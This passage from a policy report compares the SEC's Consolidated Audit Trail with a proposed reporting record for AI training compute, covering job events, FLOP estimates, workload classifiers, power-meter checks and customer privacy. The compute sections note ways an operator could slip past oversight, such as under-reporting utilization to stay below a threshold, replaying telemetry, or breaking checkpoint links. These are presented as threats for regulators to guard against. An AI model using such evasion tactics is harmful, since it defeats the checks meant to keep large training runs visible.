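CAT LLC told the SEC that firms and exchanges had reported 0.82 percent of events late over the past year, and that only 0.07 percent of events needed re-processing, meaning FINRA CAT had to redo some of its linking. On the 2024 volume of 154 trillion events, these small shares would come to about 1.3 trillion late events and 108 billion that needed re-processing.

Corrections can take much longer than the timetable suggests. CAT LLC said that in the first ten months of 2025, 99.72 percent of data reported late for the first time had arrived by 8 a.m. on T+4, but 94.2 percent of repairs and corrections came after T+60. A regulator who searches the data at T+6 may therefore see records that will be corrected months later. CAT LLC presented these figures while arguing for less re-processing, and they measure punctuality, not accuracy. A firm can report the wrong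 price on time, and the error may remain if the other party makes no conflicting report.

A late record can split an order's history into fragments if other records depend on it. If record 3 in the example above, Broker B's receipt of the order, arrives a week late, the repository will already have given one CAT-Order-ID to records 1 and 2 and a different one to records 4 to 11. In the system's early years, the late record would have joined only one of these fragments. FINRA CAT later introduced a process that attaches it to both, so that record 3 has two CAT-Order-IDs and a map shows that the fragments are connected. An analyst still has to combine the fragments. A more thorough process, called Full Replay, rebuilds the whole history as if the record had arrived on time.

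Until 2025 the SEC required FINRA CAT to run both processes every week for recent trades. FINRA CAT now has to run the simpler one only once a quarter, for trades from the past three years, and runs Full Replay only on request. A record that repairs a broken chain may therefore take up to three months to appear in the right place in searches by CAT-Order-ID.

CAT LLC wanted to end re-processing altogether and said that all the SROs found this acceptable. The SEC refused. Ending the process would have saved only $1.5 to $2 million a year more than the cuts the SEC had already allowed, and the agency argued that even a small share of unlinked records could distort an analysis if those records were important. The argument is persuasive because errors tend to cluster. If one mid-sized broker's reporting system fails for a day, the national error rate barely changes, but an investigator looking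 into that broker's customers may find most of the evidence missing.

There is a similar tension over how much feedback firms should get. The SROs asked for comment on reducing processing by notifying firms of linking errors only twice, on the mornings of T+2 and T+3. A firm could still correct a report after that and get credit for it, but the system would mark the correction late and would not confirm whether it had worked. Industry groups objected that firms would have less time to find mistakes and the data would get worse. The SROs did not formally propose the change.

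The SROs enforce the reporting rules against their members, and CAT LLC counts late submissions in its report cards. The SEC's concept release still asked whether the CAT should have to meet a specified error rate, how to calculate that rate, and whether it should vary by type of data or firm. A single average would be a poor target because it would give a misspelled handling instruction the same weight as a missing route number, though only the missing number breaks the link between an order's records.

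### Facts that firms' systems do not hold

The SEC suspended or dropped several requirements because they were too hard to meet. Most of them required firms to report information that their own systems either did not record or stored where the reporting system could not access it.

A few exchanges, for example, still have trading floors where brokers announce orders aloud and market makers call out prices. In June 2025 the SEC excluded these announcements from reporting until 31 July 2030. Commenters had argued that each floor participant would have to hire a full-time employee just for CAT reporting. The SEC doubted this because the cost estimates also covered conversations away from the floor, and because floor brokers already enter much of the information on handheld devices. It therefore rejected the SROs' request for a permanent exclusion. CAT LLC disputes that the plan ever required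 these reports.

The loss is limited for brokers' announcements, since the exemption covers only orders that also reach the CAT in electronic form. It can be greater for market makers' spoken quotes, because a quote that nobody accepts may leave no other record. The SEC has asked whether artificial intelligence could help monitor the floor, and what would stop such a system from recording everything else people say there.

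Port-level settings caused a less visible problem. A port is a connection through which a broker sends orders to an exchange or another venue, and the broker can configure it to apply the same instruction to every order. If Broker B sets its port at Exchange 2 to "do not route", the exchange must not pass the orders on to another market. The order messages normally don't include this instruction, so Broker B's order records don't either, but the rules required both Broker B and the exchange to report it.

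In November 2023, the SEC exempted senders from reporting six such settings at exchanges. In January 2026, it extended the exemption to all port-level settings that convey an order's terms, including those at brokers and alternative trading systems. The receiver must still report them. The SEC concluded that having both sides report these settings would have required a costly industry-wide effort for too little benefit. This seems sensible, since the receiver applies the setting and is best placed to know it. But if the receiver gets the setting wrong, there is no second report to check against.

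The audit trail omits some records that firms already have in a standard electronic format. An investor may electronically ask several dealers for a price, and a dealer may reply with one that it still has to confirm before any trade can happen. CAT LLC's specification of July 2023 included new events for quotes in options, due to take effect a year later, but the current edition has no such events. In January 2026 the SEC exempted these replies from reporting, with no end date, on the grounds that their value did not justify the difficulty and cost of collecting them. Regulators will still see the order that follows a successful reply, but not the losing prices, which an investigator might want if dealers were suspected of coordinating their offers.

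Representative orders are the most serious case because the exemption affects the chain itself. Suppose three customers want to buy 200, 300 and 500 shares, and their broker combines these into one order for 1,000. The larger order represents the three smaller ones, and the CAT needs a link between them to connect the eventual trade with the customers. However, some firms keep customers' orders in one system and orders to the market in another, with no direct link between the two. Nobody else can supply this link, since the exchange sees only the order for 1,000 shares.

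The deadline for reporting these links has moved repeatedly. The October 2021 edition of the CAT NMS Plan's specification gave July 2023 as the end of brokers' exemption, and the July 2022 edition gave July 2024. In January 2026 the SEC granted relief until 1 January 2028 to firms whose systems have no direct link. It acknowledged that some firms said they still had no way to report the connection for certain kinds of order. To meet the deadline, brokers would have had to rebuild their trading systems to add the missing link.

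A regulator could face the same difficulty at a cloud company if the billing system identifies the customer, the scheduling system identifies the chips, and the two systems share no job number. A trial request for one customer's records, like the one suggested earlier for setting a baseline, would reveal this before the regulator writes the rule.

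## Specifying a record for a compute job

The CAT's missing links were costly because the rules required brokers to report connections that their systems had never stored. A compute regulator can avoid some of that cost by building its job record from data that operators already keep.

The idea of checking training runs through records of computing comes mainly from two papers. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in their memory. Developers would keep enough detail about each run to explain the snapshots to an inspector, and someone would monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could secretly stockpile a large number of chips. A year later, *Governing Through the Cloud* concluded that cloud companies could estimate a customer's compute, and probably recognize large training runs, mostly from information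 they already had. Shavit's snapshots require new chip firmware, so existing records are the easier place to start. Researchers have since tested how well basic measurements distinguish training from other work, and have looked for measurements that an operator can't falsify.

### What operators already log

On a shared cluster, a program called a scheduler assigns jobs to machines and keeps a record of each job. Slurm is a widely used free scheduler. SchedMD's *sacct*, the manual page for Slurm's accounting command, lists more than a hundred fields. They include the user and account, the times the job was submitted, started and ended, the machines it ran on, the energy it used, and whether it finished, failed or ran out of time.

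Such a record is good evidence that an account held certain machines for a certain period, but weaker evidence of what the machines did, since the recorded launch command may reveal little about the program's purpose. Slurm also enters zero for some measurements that a system fails to supply, so a job recorded as using no processor time may have been busy throughout. The energy figure is accurate only if no other job shared the machines. Administrators can also edit some fields afterwards, including the job's comment.

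Cloud companies also keep billing records, which customers can hardly alter, according to *Governing Through the Cloud*. It reports that the companies charge for on-demand machines by periods of seconds to hours, or reserve machines for days to months. A bill shows who is paying and the most the customer could have computed, but not whether the chips were busy. A customer who rents whole machines may also run its own scheduler, so the cloud company's records could contain a single three-month reservation and no individual jobs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that billing data cover only one provider at a time and miss companies that compute on their own premises.

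A third source is telemetry, which is regular readings from counters built into the chips. NVIDIA's *Profiling*, part of the manual for the company's monitoring software, describes counters for how busy a chip's arithmetic units and memory are and how much data it exchanges with other chips. The software reads them once a second by default. The readings are averages, so they can show that a chip was working hard but not which code it was running. Engineers sometimes pause collection to use a more detailed tool, and the software then returns blank values. An operator should report these as missing, because treating them as idle time would lower the estimate of the job's size.

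### Proposed events and fields

The events and fields in the two tables below are original to this reference. They follow the CAT's method of reporting each step separately, but use seven events instead of dozens.

| Event | When the operator reports it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A customer or internal team asks for a large block of chips | Number and model of chips, period, stated purpose |
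| Allocation | The operator reserves particular chips | Allocation number, serial numbers of the chips, site, period |
| Start | A job begins on those chips | Job number, run number, number format |
| Pause | The job stops but may continue | Reason, whether other jobs can use the chips |
| Resume | The job continues | Number of chips now in use |
| Move | The job continues on different chips | Old and new allocation numbers |
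| End | The job finishes or fails, or someone cancels it | Chip-hours, average utilization, energy, outcome |

Slurm already records much of this information, but pauses and moves are the main exceptions. It records the total time a job was suspended but not each suspension. Because Slurm can give a suspended job's processors to other jobs, a regulator without separate pause reports might count the same chips twice. Slurm also has no field for moves, so a move may appear only as a restart on a different list of machines.

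Of the seven events, the request least clearly belongs in the record. Requests could reveal that a customer approached several operators for chips, much as cancelled orders reveal a spoofer's intentions. But a request for 20,000 chips may consist of months of negotiation by email, which no scheduler records. The SEC exempted dealers' provisional option quotes from the CAT because their value didn't justify the difficulty of collecting them. A compute regulator could reasonably begin with allocations and add requests later if investigators need them.

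| Field | Likely source | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and site | Allocation record | Shows where the job ran |
| Customer code | Billing account | Lets a regulator add up one customer's jobs |
| Allocation number | Billing or allocation record | Connects the bill with the jobs |
| Job number | Scheduler | Connects the events of one job |
| Run number | Customer | Connects the jobs that train one model |
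| Chip model, count and serial numbers | Inventory, telemetry | Gives the peak speed and allows a check against sales |
| Start, end and pauses | Scheduler | Gives the running time |
| Number format | Customer | Identifies the right peak speed |
| Utilization | Telemetry | Converts peak speed into work done |
| Energy and electricity meter number | Scheduler, power meter | Allows a check against the electricity supply |

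An operator running a job for itself would fill in the customer's fields itself. Most of the fields describe hardware and time, but the customer code raises problems of identity and privacy that the CAT's builders struggled with for years.

The specification should define its fields without relying on one manufacturer's terms. NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers* shows that each chip can report its model name and serial number, which would help fill in the record automatically. But AMD's *List of Available Metrics* has its own names for measures of chip activity. If each operator copied the closest matching counter into a field called "utilization", the figures would not be comparable.

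### Estimating total computation

The record's main purpose is to let a regulator estimate the size of a job. The total computation *C*, in FLOP, is

*C* = *N* × *P* × *U* × *T*

where *N* is the number of chips, *P* is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, *U* is utilization (the fraction of peak speed that the job achieves), and *T* is the running time in seconds.

Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days on 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40 percent utilization, the cluster performs 50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

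The operator should know the number of chips and the running time precisely, so most of the uncertainty comes from utilization and peak speed. Peak speed depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number (the number format). Halving the bits typically doubles the peak speed. The table gives the total for the same 50,000 chips over 90 days under different assumptions.

| Utilization | 16-bit format, peak of 10¹⁵ | 8-bit format, peak of 2 × 10¹⁵ |
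|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 30% | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 40% | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 50% | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 3.9 × 10²⁶ |

In the 16-bit format, this run exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP if utilization is above about 26 percent. An operator who reported 25 percent when the true figure was 40 percent would make the run appear to fall below a 10²⁶ threshold. Switching to an 8-bit format would probably not double the actual speed, because other parts of the system can limit the chips' speed, and many runs use more than one format. If the record doesn't show which peak speed applies, the regulator can use the highest among the run's formats and treat the result as an upper estimate.

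Telemetry can overstate utilization. In an example in NVIDIA's manual, a counter on an A100 chip shows the matrix units active about 93 percent of the time while the chip performs about 253 trillion operations a second. The chip's rated peak is 312 trillion, so its utilization under the formula is about 81 percent. Another counter counts a processor as active even when its tasks are waiting for data. An operator should therefore report which counter it used and how it converted the reading.

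Even careful estimates can be hard to reproduce if their assumptions are missing. *Governing Through the Cloud* estimated that a run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 60,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips for 90 days at 34 percent utilization. These figures give 10²⁶ only if each chip's peak speed is about 6.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The H100's peak in the 16-bit format is close to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which would make the total about 1.6 × 10²⁶.

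European regulators already accept such estimates. An annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI models covers both a hardware-based method and one based on the model's design. According to a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), developers must keep records of the method they used, and the guidelines allow a 30 percent margin of error. For the 90-day run, that margin would cover totals from about 1.1 × 10²⁶ to 2.0 × 10²⁶. An example in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* converts 370,000 hours on H100 chips into 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which implies a useful speed of about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, somewhat faster than the 4 × 10¹⁴ assumed here.

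*Training compute thresholds*, a study written for the EU's AI law, also discusses both methods, and a regulator can use one to check the other. Training the common type of language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or fragment of a word in the training data). A model with 10¹² parameters trained on 2.6 × 10¹³ tokens needs about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the developer declares these figures, the implied utilization of the operator's 50,000 chips is 40 percent, which is plausible. If the developer instead declares 6 × 10¹³ tokens, the implied utilization is about 93 percent, far higher than large training runs achieve. That could mean the developer used an 8-bit format or did part of the training on chips that the operator's record doesn't cover.

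Operators should report a running total every week or so during long jobs, as well as the start and end. The example run passes 10²⁵ FLOP on its sixth day and 10²⁶ on its 58th, but its end event comes only after day 90. Under the EU rules, as WilmerHale describes them, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP. An operator that reported only the start and end of the job could not help to enforce this deadline.

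### Linking jobs into a training run

The CAT's method of matching reports requires a second party. A company that trains on its own chips has no second party, and a cloud company and its customer don't necessarily exchange a common number each time a job starts.

A single training run can also consist of many jobs. It may stop and restart because machines fail, engineers change settings, or the scheduler reassigns some of the chips to other work. If the 90-day run stopped and restarted 60 times, it would produce 61 jobs averaging about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP each. A rule that required reports only for jobs above 10²⁵ FLOP might miss all of them. The threshold should therefore apply to a customer's total FLOP across all jobs in a period.

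The proposed record has a run number, which the customer would assign and repeat on every related job, because existing job numbers do not reliably link these jobs. SchedMD explains that Slurm gives a job a new unique identifier whenever it restarts or changes size. A separate field keeps the original identifier after a change in size, but not after a restart. A search for a job number generally returns only the latest matching record unless the analyst asks for duplicates. Even a complete list of records would not connect jobs that an engineer submitted separately to continue the same training.

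A regulator could get a stronger link from checkpoints, the saved copies of a model from which training resumes after an interruption. For each job, the customer would have to report a short digital fingerprint of the checkpoint the job loaded and of the last one it saved, since cloud companies normally don't inspect customers' data. If one job's final fingerprint matched another's first, the repository could join them as the CAT joins a route and a receipt. A dishonest customer could break the link by changing one number in the file, so the method would mainly help honest developers keep their records in order. Shavit's snapshots could test the claim that one job continued another, but they depend on hardware and inspection arrangements that do not yet exist.

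Even perfect links would not settle how to count compute. When a broker splits an order for 1,000 shares, the pieces must add up to 1,000, so a missing piece indicates an error. The compute totals for finished models need not add up to the compute a company used, because developers can train several models from copies of the same base model. Suppose a company spends 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP on a base model, then trains one copy into a coding model and another into a medical model, using 10²⁵ FLOP for each. The company has used 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the total for each finished model, including the base model, is 1.7 × 10²⁶. The record therefore needs a field alongside the run number to identify the earlier run that produced the starting model, and the law must specify whether it means the company's total or each model's.

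### Telling training from other work

Much large-scale computing is inference, and training takes several forms. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually on less data. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, a scoring system rates them, and the developer trains the model on the results, so a single run alternates between ordinary training and something like inference. A bill for 10,000 chips over a month could be for any of these.

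The regulator does not always need to know whether a job was training or inference. *Governing Through the Cloud* points out that the total compute a customer used is an upper limit on the size of any single job. The regulator can therefore ignore any customer whose total is below the threshold. Classification matters for customers above it, especially those who run large inference services and could be mistaken for unreported trainers.

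When *Governing Through the Cloud* appeared in 2024, the best evidence on classifying compute jobs came from a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs on an academic cluster. Classifiers trained on it distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95 percent accuracy. The paper warned that researchers had run most of the labeled jobs themselves, on a limited range of hardware, and that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each error led to a report to a regulator.

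Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested a larger range of chips. They ran 162 kinds of work on nine NVIDIA models, from a laptop chip to the large B200, and collected nine basic readings once a second, covering power, temperature, memory use and similar quantities. The readings contained no information about the code or data. A classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy, but was noticeably less accurate on some jobs that the researchers had deliberately disguised.

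The classifier's accuracy is less reassuring when training is rare. It recognized 98.9 percent of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work. If a regulator applied it to 10,000 large jobs, of which 100 were training, the classifier would flag about 99 of the training jobs and about 303 of the others, so about three out of four alerts would be false. A regulator could handle 400 inquiries, but it couldn't treat an alert as evidence of a violation. The error rates also might not hold on a cluster of 50,000 chips, since the largest machines in the study had eight.

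The tests also omit some distinctions that a regulator might need. Rahman and Tajdari put fine-tuning in the same class as other training, and their categories do not include reinforcement learning. A regulator would probably have to ask the company whether it had trained a new model or adjusted an old one. The job record should therefore keep the customer's stated purpose separate from the operator's classification, and identify the classifier's version. If researchers later find that one version made systematic errors, the regulator will know which records to recheck.

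All these methods depend on genuine readings. An operator that controls the monitoring software could invent readings or replay them from an innocent job. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses meters inside the chip that would count its activity, and confidential computing, which could let a customer prove particular facts about a job without revealing its code or data. Such methods could make an operator's report more trustworthy, but a second party could provide a more independent check.

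### Who could provide a second report

When a developer rents its chips, it is the obvious candidate to report alongside the cloud company, because the two know different things. The cloud company knows which chips were used and for how many hours, while the developer knows the model's size and the amount of training data. If both report, the calculation of implied utilization described above can be used to check both reports. It provides little protection if the two agree on consistent false figures.

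Chip sales records come from outside the operator, as Shavit intended. A manufacturer can say how many chips it sold to a company and, if it keeps serial numbers, which ones. Like a chip register, these records could reveal chips missing from the job records, and serial numbers would also expose a chip listed as working full-time on two jobs at once. But they cannot show what a chip did, and they become less accurate as owners resell, move and discard hardware.

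Network providers are less promising. *Governing Through the Cloud* expects a large training run to exchange relatively little data with outside networks, because most of its traffic stays inside the cluster. An internet provider would see little of a run in one building. It might notice a large file being sent to another operator, but a 2-terabyte checkpoint could cross a 10-gigabit connection in under half an hour, and an encrypted checkpoint looks much like any other large file.

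Electricity use is harder to hide. If each chip and its share of cooling and other equipment drew 1.5 kilowatts (an illustrative figure), the 50,000-chip cluster would draw 75 megawatts. An ordinary utility meter would register about 162 gigawatt-hours over 90 days. If the operator's job records accounted for only half of that, the regulator would have good reason to ask about the rest. The comparison would be rough, because power does not rise in proportion to useful work and the utility meter could miss electricity from the operator's own generators. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that a power reading alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate modeling or other heavy computing.

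More detailed power measurements may narrow that gap. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy. Training was easiest to recognize when the chip updated the model's internal numbers, which doesn't happen during inference. Because an inspector would own the probe, the operator could not simply rewrite its readings. A follow-up, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), uses this kind of measurement to check operators' declarations.

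The experiment used only one chip, and putting probes on 50,000 would be impractical. A sample might be enough to detect a large run. If an operator secretly trained on 20,000 of its 50,000 chips, the chance that ten randomly placed probes would all miss the training chips is about 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6 percent. This assumes that the operator cannot keep the work off the chips with probes, so the inspector would have to hide the probes or move them without notice.

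A single meter for the whole building would be easier to install. During training, chips compute at high power, then draw less while they exchange results, and they repeat this cycle about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a tracking method from sonar to detect the cycle, because its timing drifts as machines slow down or heat up. The method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of the five-minute observations. The meter would have to take at least two readings a second, far more than a utility needs for billing.

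These results come from simulated power data, and no one yet knows how well the method would work in a real data center. Kimpson and colleagues also note that the meter detects a regular cycle, so other work with a similar cycle could trigger it. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a 1 percent false-alarm rate would produce almost three false alarms a day at a site with no training, unless the inspector combined observations over a longer period. Even so, this is the most promising second report for companies that train on their own chips, because it depends on neither the operator's software nor a customer's cooperation.

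For these checks, a job record needs to include the ID of the meter that measures the chips' power, to match against the utility's readings, and the chips' serial numbers, to match against sales lists. Operators could add both fields with little extra work while they are building their reporting systems. The SEC's repeated extensions for representative orders suggest that adding them later could take years.

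## Deciding what customer information to collect and how to protect it

The job record proposed above includes a customer code, because without one a regulator cannot add up a developer's jobs at several operators. The CAT needs a code for the same reason, but the plan that the SEC approved in 2016 also required brokers to report each customer's name, address, date of birth and social security number. The SEC has since dropped all four, because it concluded that regulators can work with the code and ask brokers for the rest.

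### Removing the personal data

The SEC originally wanted customers' personal details so that regulators could quickly find out who was behind suspicious trading. Names and birth dates would also help the system tell customers apart. To limit the damage from a theft, the plan kept personal data in a separate database and attached only codes to the orders. Brokers and others still objected to gathering so many investors' details in one place, and the SEC scaled back its requirements in stages.

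| Date | What the SEC did | Customer details that brokers still had to report |
|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Approved the plan | Names, addresses, birth dates, social security or taxpayer numbers, account numbers |
| March 2020 | Exempted tax numbers, account numbers and full birth dates | Names, addresses, birth years |
| February 2025 | Exempted names, addresses and birth years of US individuals | The same details for foreign individuals, and company names and addresses |
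| January 2026 | Removed these fields for all customers and let the SROs delete stored data | Scrambled identifiers, the type of customer, public identifiers for some companies |

The first exemption came a month before the SEC let brokers begin reporting in phases, so social security numbers should have entered the CAT only by mistake. The CAT also collected employer identification numbers, which have nine digits too, and the SROs were concerned that a broker could enter a person's social security number in the company field. The SEC accepted this as a reason to drop the employer numbers as well.

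The SEC's *Exemption From The Requirement To Report Certain Personally Identifiable Information* (2025) gives the risk of impersonation as the reason for the second exemption. A thief who knew a customer's name, address and birth year might pose as the customer, or as the broker, and get into the account. But the exemption was optional, so brokers could keep reporting the data. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System* (2026), issued on 13 January, ended that choice by removing the fields from the system.

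In that order, the SEC acknowledged that regulators would lose something. It gave two main reasons for changing its mind since 2016: criminals had become more sophisticated, and regulators had a "relatively efficient" indirect way to get customers' names. But the second reason already applied in 2016, when regulators could request names from brokers through the blue sheets. The SEC might have reached its present design at the start if it had asked what storing names would add when regulators had a code for each customer and the right to request the name.

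Deleting data was slow and legally complicated. CAT LLC outlined a schedule in which regulators would lose access to the old details after about three months, and the system would later begin rejecting new ones. Final deletion would start 9 to 12 months after FINRA CAT had moved and checked the remaining data, and would take another two or three months. On that schedule, some names could remain on file well into 2027. The SROs also needed an exemption from an SEC rule that requires them to preserve their records. Their draft had declared that the plan overrode the law, but the SEC removed that claim. A compute regulator should write the deletion dates into its original rule, since a general duty to keep records could otherwise prevent it from deleting data it no longer wants.

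### How the customer code works

The code that remains is the CAT Customer ID (CCID). For a US individual, the system produces it in four steps:

1. The broker runs the customer's social security number through a fixed formula. The result is a scrambled value called a transformed identifier (TID). All brokers use the same formula, so the same number always produces the same TID.
2. The broker sends the TID to an isolated part of the CAT, separately from its other customer data.
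3. This subsystem transforms the TID into a CCID. If it has received the TID before, it returns the existing CCID. The broker never learns the code.
4. The CAT matches the CCID with the broker's own code for the account, and adds the CCID to every order from that account.

Suppose a woman has accounts at Brokers A and B. Both brokers send the same TID, so her orders from both accounts carry the same CCID. An analyst can see that the same person placed all the orders, but not who she is. Regulatory staff who already have a suspect's social security number can also enter it in the search tool to get the suspect's CCID, then use that to find the suspect's trading at every broker.

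CAT LLC has since proposed, in a letter filed with the SEC, that brokers report with each order the data used to generate the code, so the arrangement of these steps may change.

The first transformation provides little secrecy. The Financial Information Forum, an industry group, pointed out that only a billion nine-digit numbers exist. Anyone who knows the formula, a standard one called SHA-256, can apply it to all of them, store the results and look up any stolen TID. A single graphics card can compute all the results in about a second. Adding a secret key to the formula would normally prevent this, but thousands of brokers would need the same key, so it would not stay secret for long.

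The Forum therefore asked CAT LLC to stop keeping TIDs in their current form. CAT LLC replied that the subsystem has to recognize a TID it has seen before. Otherwise it would give the same customer a new CCID each time, and nobody could follow that customer's trading even at one broker. The SEC agreed with CAT LLC because the TIDs sit in an isolated database that only a few approved staff can enter, temporarily and to fix operational problems. The main protection for investors' tax numbers is therefore control of that database, since the scrambling is only a minor obstacle to anyone who gets in.

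Foreign customers cause a different problem because they may have no US tax number. A Brazilian trader might open an account at Broker A with a passport and another at Broker B with a national identity card. The brokers would send different TIDs, and the CAT would assign two CCIDs. If the trader placed spoof orders through Broker A and bought through Broker B, the orders would appear to come from two unrelated people.

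Regulators could previously compare names, addresses and birth years to find such duplicates, but the 2026 order removed those too. CAT LLC tells brokers which document to use, and the system still marks foreign customers' trades, but neither measure would let an analyst link the trader's two codes. The SEC acknowledged that regulators may have to contact more brokers to find out whether a foreign customer has several codes, and that the change could delay "swift and covert actions" to protect US markets.

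### What regulators lost

An analyst who finds a suspicious pattern now has to ask a broker who the customer is. If one CCID covers accounts at five brokers, any of the five should be able to supply the name. CAT LLC told the SEC that the delay from asking brokers would matter only rarely. SEC staff found that the delay could be material but generally did not impede investigations. Nobody published the waiting times, though they would have been easy to measure once brokers began using the 2025 exemption.

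Some searches are harder to replace. Regulators can no longer narrow a search to customers at one address, which might have helped them find relatives who traded on the same tip. The SEC expects that some work may stop because getting the details from brokers would take too much effort. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, called the removal a mistake for this reason and argued that criminals could steal the same details from banks and brokers anyway. The SEC replied that it could at least remove the risk within the SROs' control.

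Better Markets has a point, because requests for names create risks too. The Financial Information Forum warned that the removal could greatly increase the use of blue sheets, which contain social security numbers in plain text. Each reply covers far fewer people than the old database did, so one stolen reply would do less damage. But blue sheets give the social security number, the most sensitive number, less protection than the CAT does. The SEC has urged the SROs and brokers to build a better way to request names, but did not require it to be ready before the removal.

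FINRA, which uses the CAT heavily, told the SEC that it could oversee the market without customers' names. That is good evidence that regulators can tolerate losing the names, though FINRA had proposed removing personal data and was therefore unlikely to say it needed them.

### Davidson v. Atkins

Some critics object to the CAT even if it doesn't hold customers' names. In April 2024, two investors and the National Center for Public Policy Research (NCPPR), a conservative think tank, sued the SEC, its chairman and CAT LLC in a federal court in Texas. The case, *Davidson v. Gensler*, became *Davidson v. Atkins* when the SEC chairman changed. NCPPR's *Class-Action Complaint for Declaratory, Injunctive, and Mandamus Relief* (2024) accuses the SEC of creating one of the largest government-mandated collections of personal financial data in US history without authority from Congress. *The Panopticon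 is here* (Tonkovic, 2024) reported that the plaintiffs want the court to declare Rule 613 void and block its implementation.

The plaintiffs' main constitutional claim rests on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Police usually need grounds to suspect someone before searching their private records. The CAT instead collects everyone's trades, and regulators decide later whose to look at. The New Civil Liberties Alliance (NCLA), which represents the plaintiffs, calls this a "seize-first, search-later scheme". The plaintiffs also claim violations of the Fifth Amendment, which guarantees due process, and of the First, because investment decisions can reveal a person's associations and beliefs (NCLA, 2025).

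The SEC (2024) replied that the plaintiffs had sued in the wrong court, twelve years too late, and without a plausible injury. Under the Exchange Act, the main federal law on securities trading, challenges to this kind of rule must be filed in an appeals court within 60 days. The SEC also argued that the act gives it ample authority for the CAT.

The SEC can respond to the Fourth Amendment claim by citing *United States v. Miller* (1976), in which the Supreme Court found that bank customers had no protected privacy interest in their banks' records. Brokers' records look similar, but in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Court declined to apply that reasoning to mobile phone location history. NCLA (2026) argues that the Court's June 2026 decision in *Chatrie v. United States*, which also concerned phone locations, helps the plaintiffs because the CAT collects even more. A court might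 disagree, since location records can reveal far more about someone's private life than records of share purchases.

Removing names has not settled the dispute over privacy. SIFMA told the SEC that once a regulator links an investor to a CCID, it can in theory follow that person's trading forever without evidence of wrongdoing, including trades unrelated to its reason for asking. The New York Stock Exchange countered that CCIDs pose no privacy risk because they contain no personal information. They don't contain any, but they are permanent, so they can be used to track someone, and staff can find a person's CCID from a social security number. The SEC gave a better answer, which is that the plan restricts access and requires logs of searches. These safeguards limit misuse but don't address the objection to collecting the data at all.

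No court appears to have decided these questions. On 7 July 2025, the judge paused the case until 15 January 2026 while the SEC reviewed the CAT, according to Katten's *Texas Court Stays CAT Class Action, But Reporting Must Continue*. Law360's *Davidson et al v. Atkins et al* (2024), a running page on the case, records that the plaintiffs opposed further delay in January 2026. But the court granted a second six-month pause. The SEC then asked for a third, which NCLA opposed on 22 July 2026. It is unclear whether the judge granted the third pause.

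The SEC's proposed takeover could change the case again. If the agency rescinds Rule 613, the plaintiffs will have to direct their claims at its replacement, Rule 17a-26. The new rule's number suggests that it rests on section 17 of the Exchange Act, which lets the SEC require records from brokers. Vollmer (2024), in *Amicus Brief of Andrew Vollmer*, argued that the SEC had based the CAT on section 11A, which concerns the national market system, and had merely listed section 17 among its sources of authority. Relying openly on section 17 might answer that criticism, but not the constitutional claims. NCLA's lawyers maintain that even Congress could not authorize such a database.

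### Access, breaches and liability

The SEC and the brokers have mostly argued about possible harm. SIFMA (2025) called the CAT "a ripe target for cyber criminals", and the SEC warned of impersonation, lawsuits and lost trust. There is no public record of anyone stealing data from the CAT or of an official misusing it, though a breach could go unnoticed or unreported. The case for removing personal data therefore rests on the size of the possible loss.

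The SEC supported its claim of growing danger with FBI statistics showing that complaints of internet crime rose from 351,937 in 2018 to 800,944 in 2022. However, complaints about personal data breaches, the category closest to the harm it feared, rose only 16 percent, from 50,642 to 58,859. Neither figure measures the risk to a well-guarded government database.

The SEC's own security breaches are more relevant. In 2016, intruders broke into EDGAR, the system through which companies file reports with the agency, and stole unpublished earnings reports. The SEC disclosed the breach in September 2017 and later accused a group of traders of making more than $4 million from the stolen information. In January 2024, someone took over the agency's X account and falsely announced that the agency had approved bitcoin funds. Neither incident involved the CAT, but the EDGAR theft is a useful warning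 for a repository of compute records because the thieves wanted companies' secrets rather than people's identities.

Every person with access to a system is another possible way into it. Under the 2016 plan, the CAT was expected to have about 3,000 users at the SEC and the SROs. Bulk downloads add to the risk because each copy needs its own protection and the CAT's operator can't see what happens to it. In 2020 the SEC proposed requiring regulators to analyze the data in secure workspaces and limiting downloads from the search tool, but it does not appear to have adopted the proposal. Brady (2025), in *Declawing The CAT*, notes that despite the cost cuts, the SEC required FINRA CAT to keep monitoring and logging searches and bulk extracts. Reviewing these logs helps to catch dishonest officials after they misuse the data.

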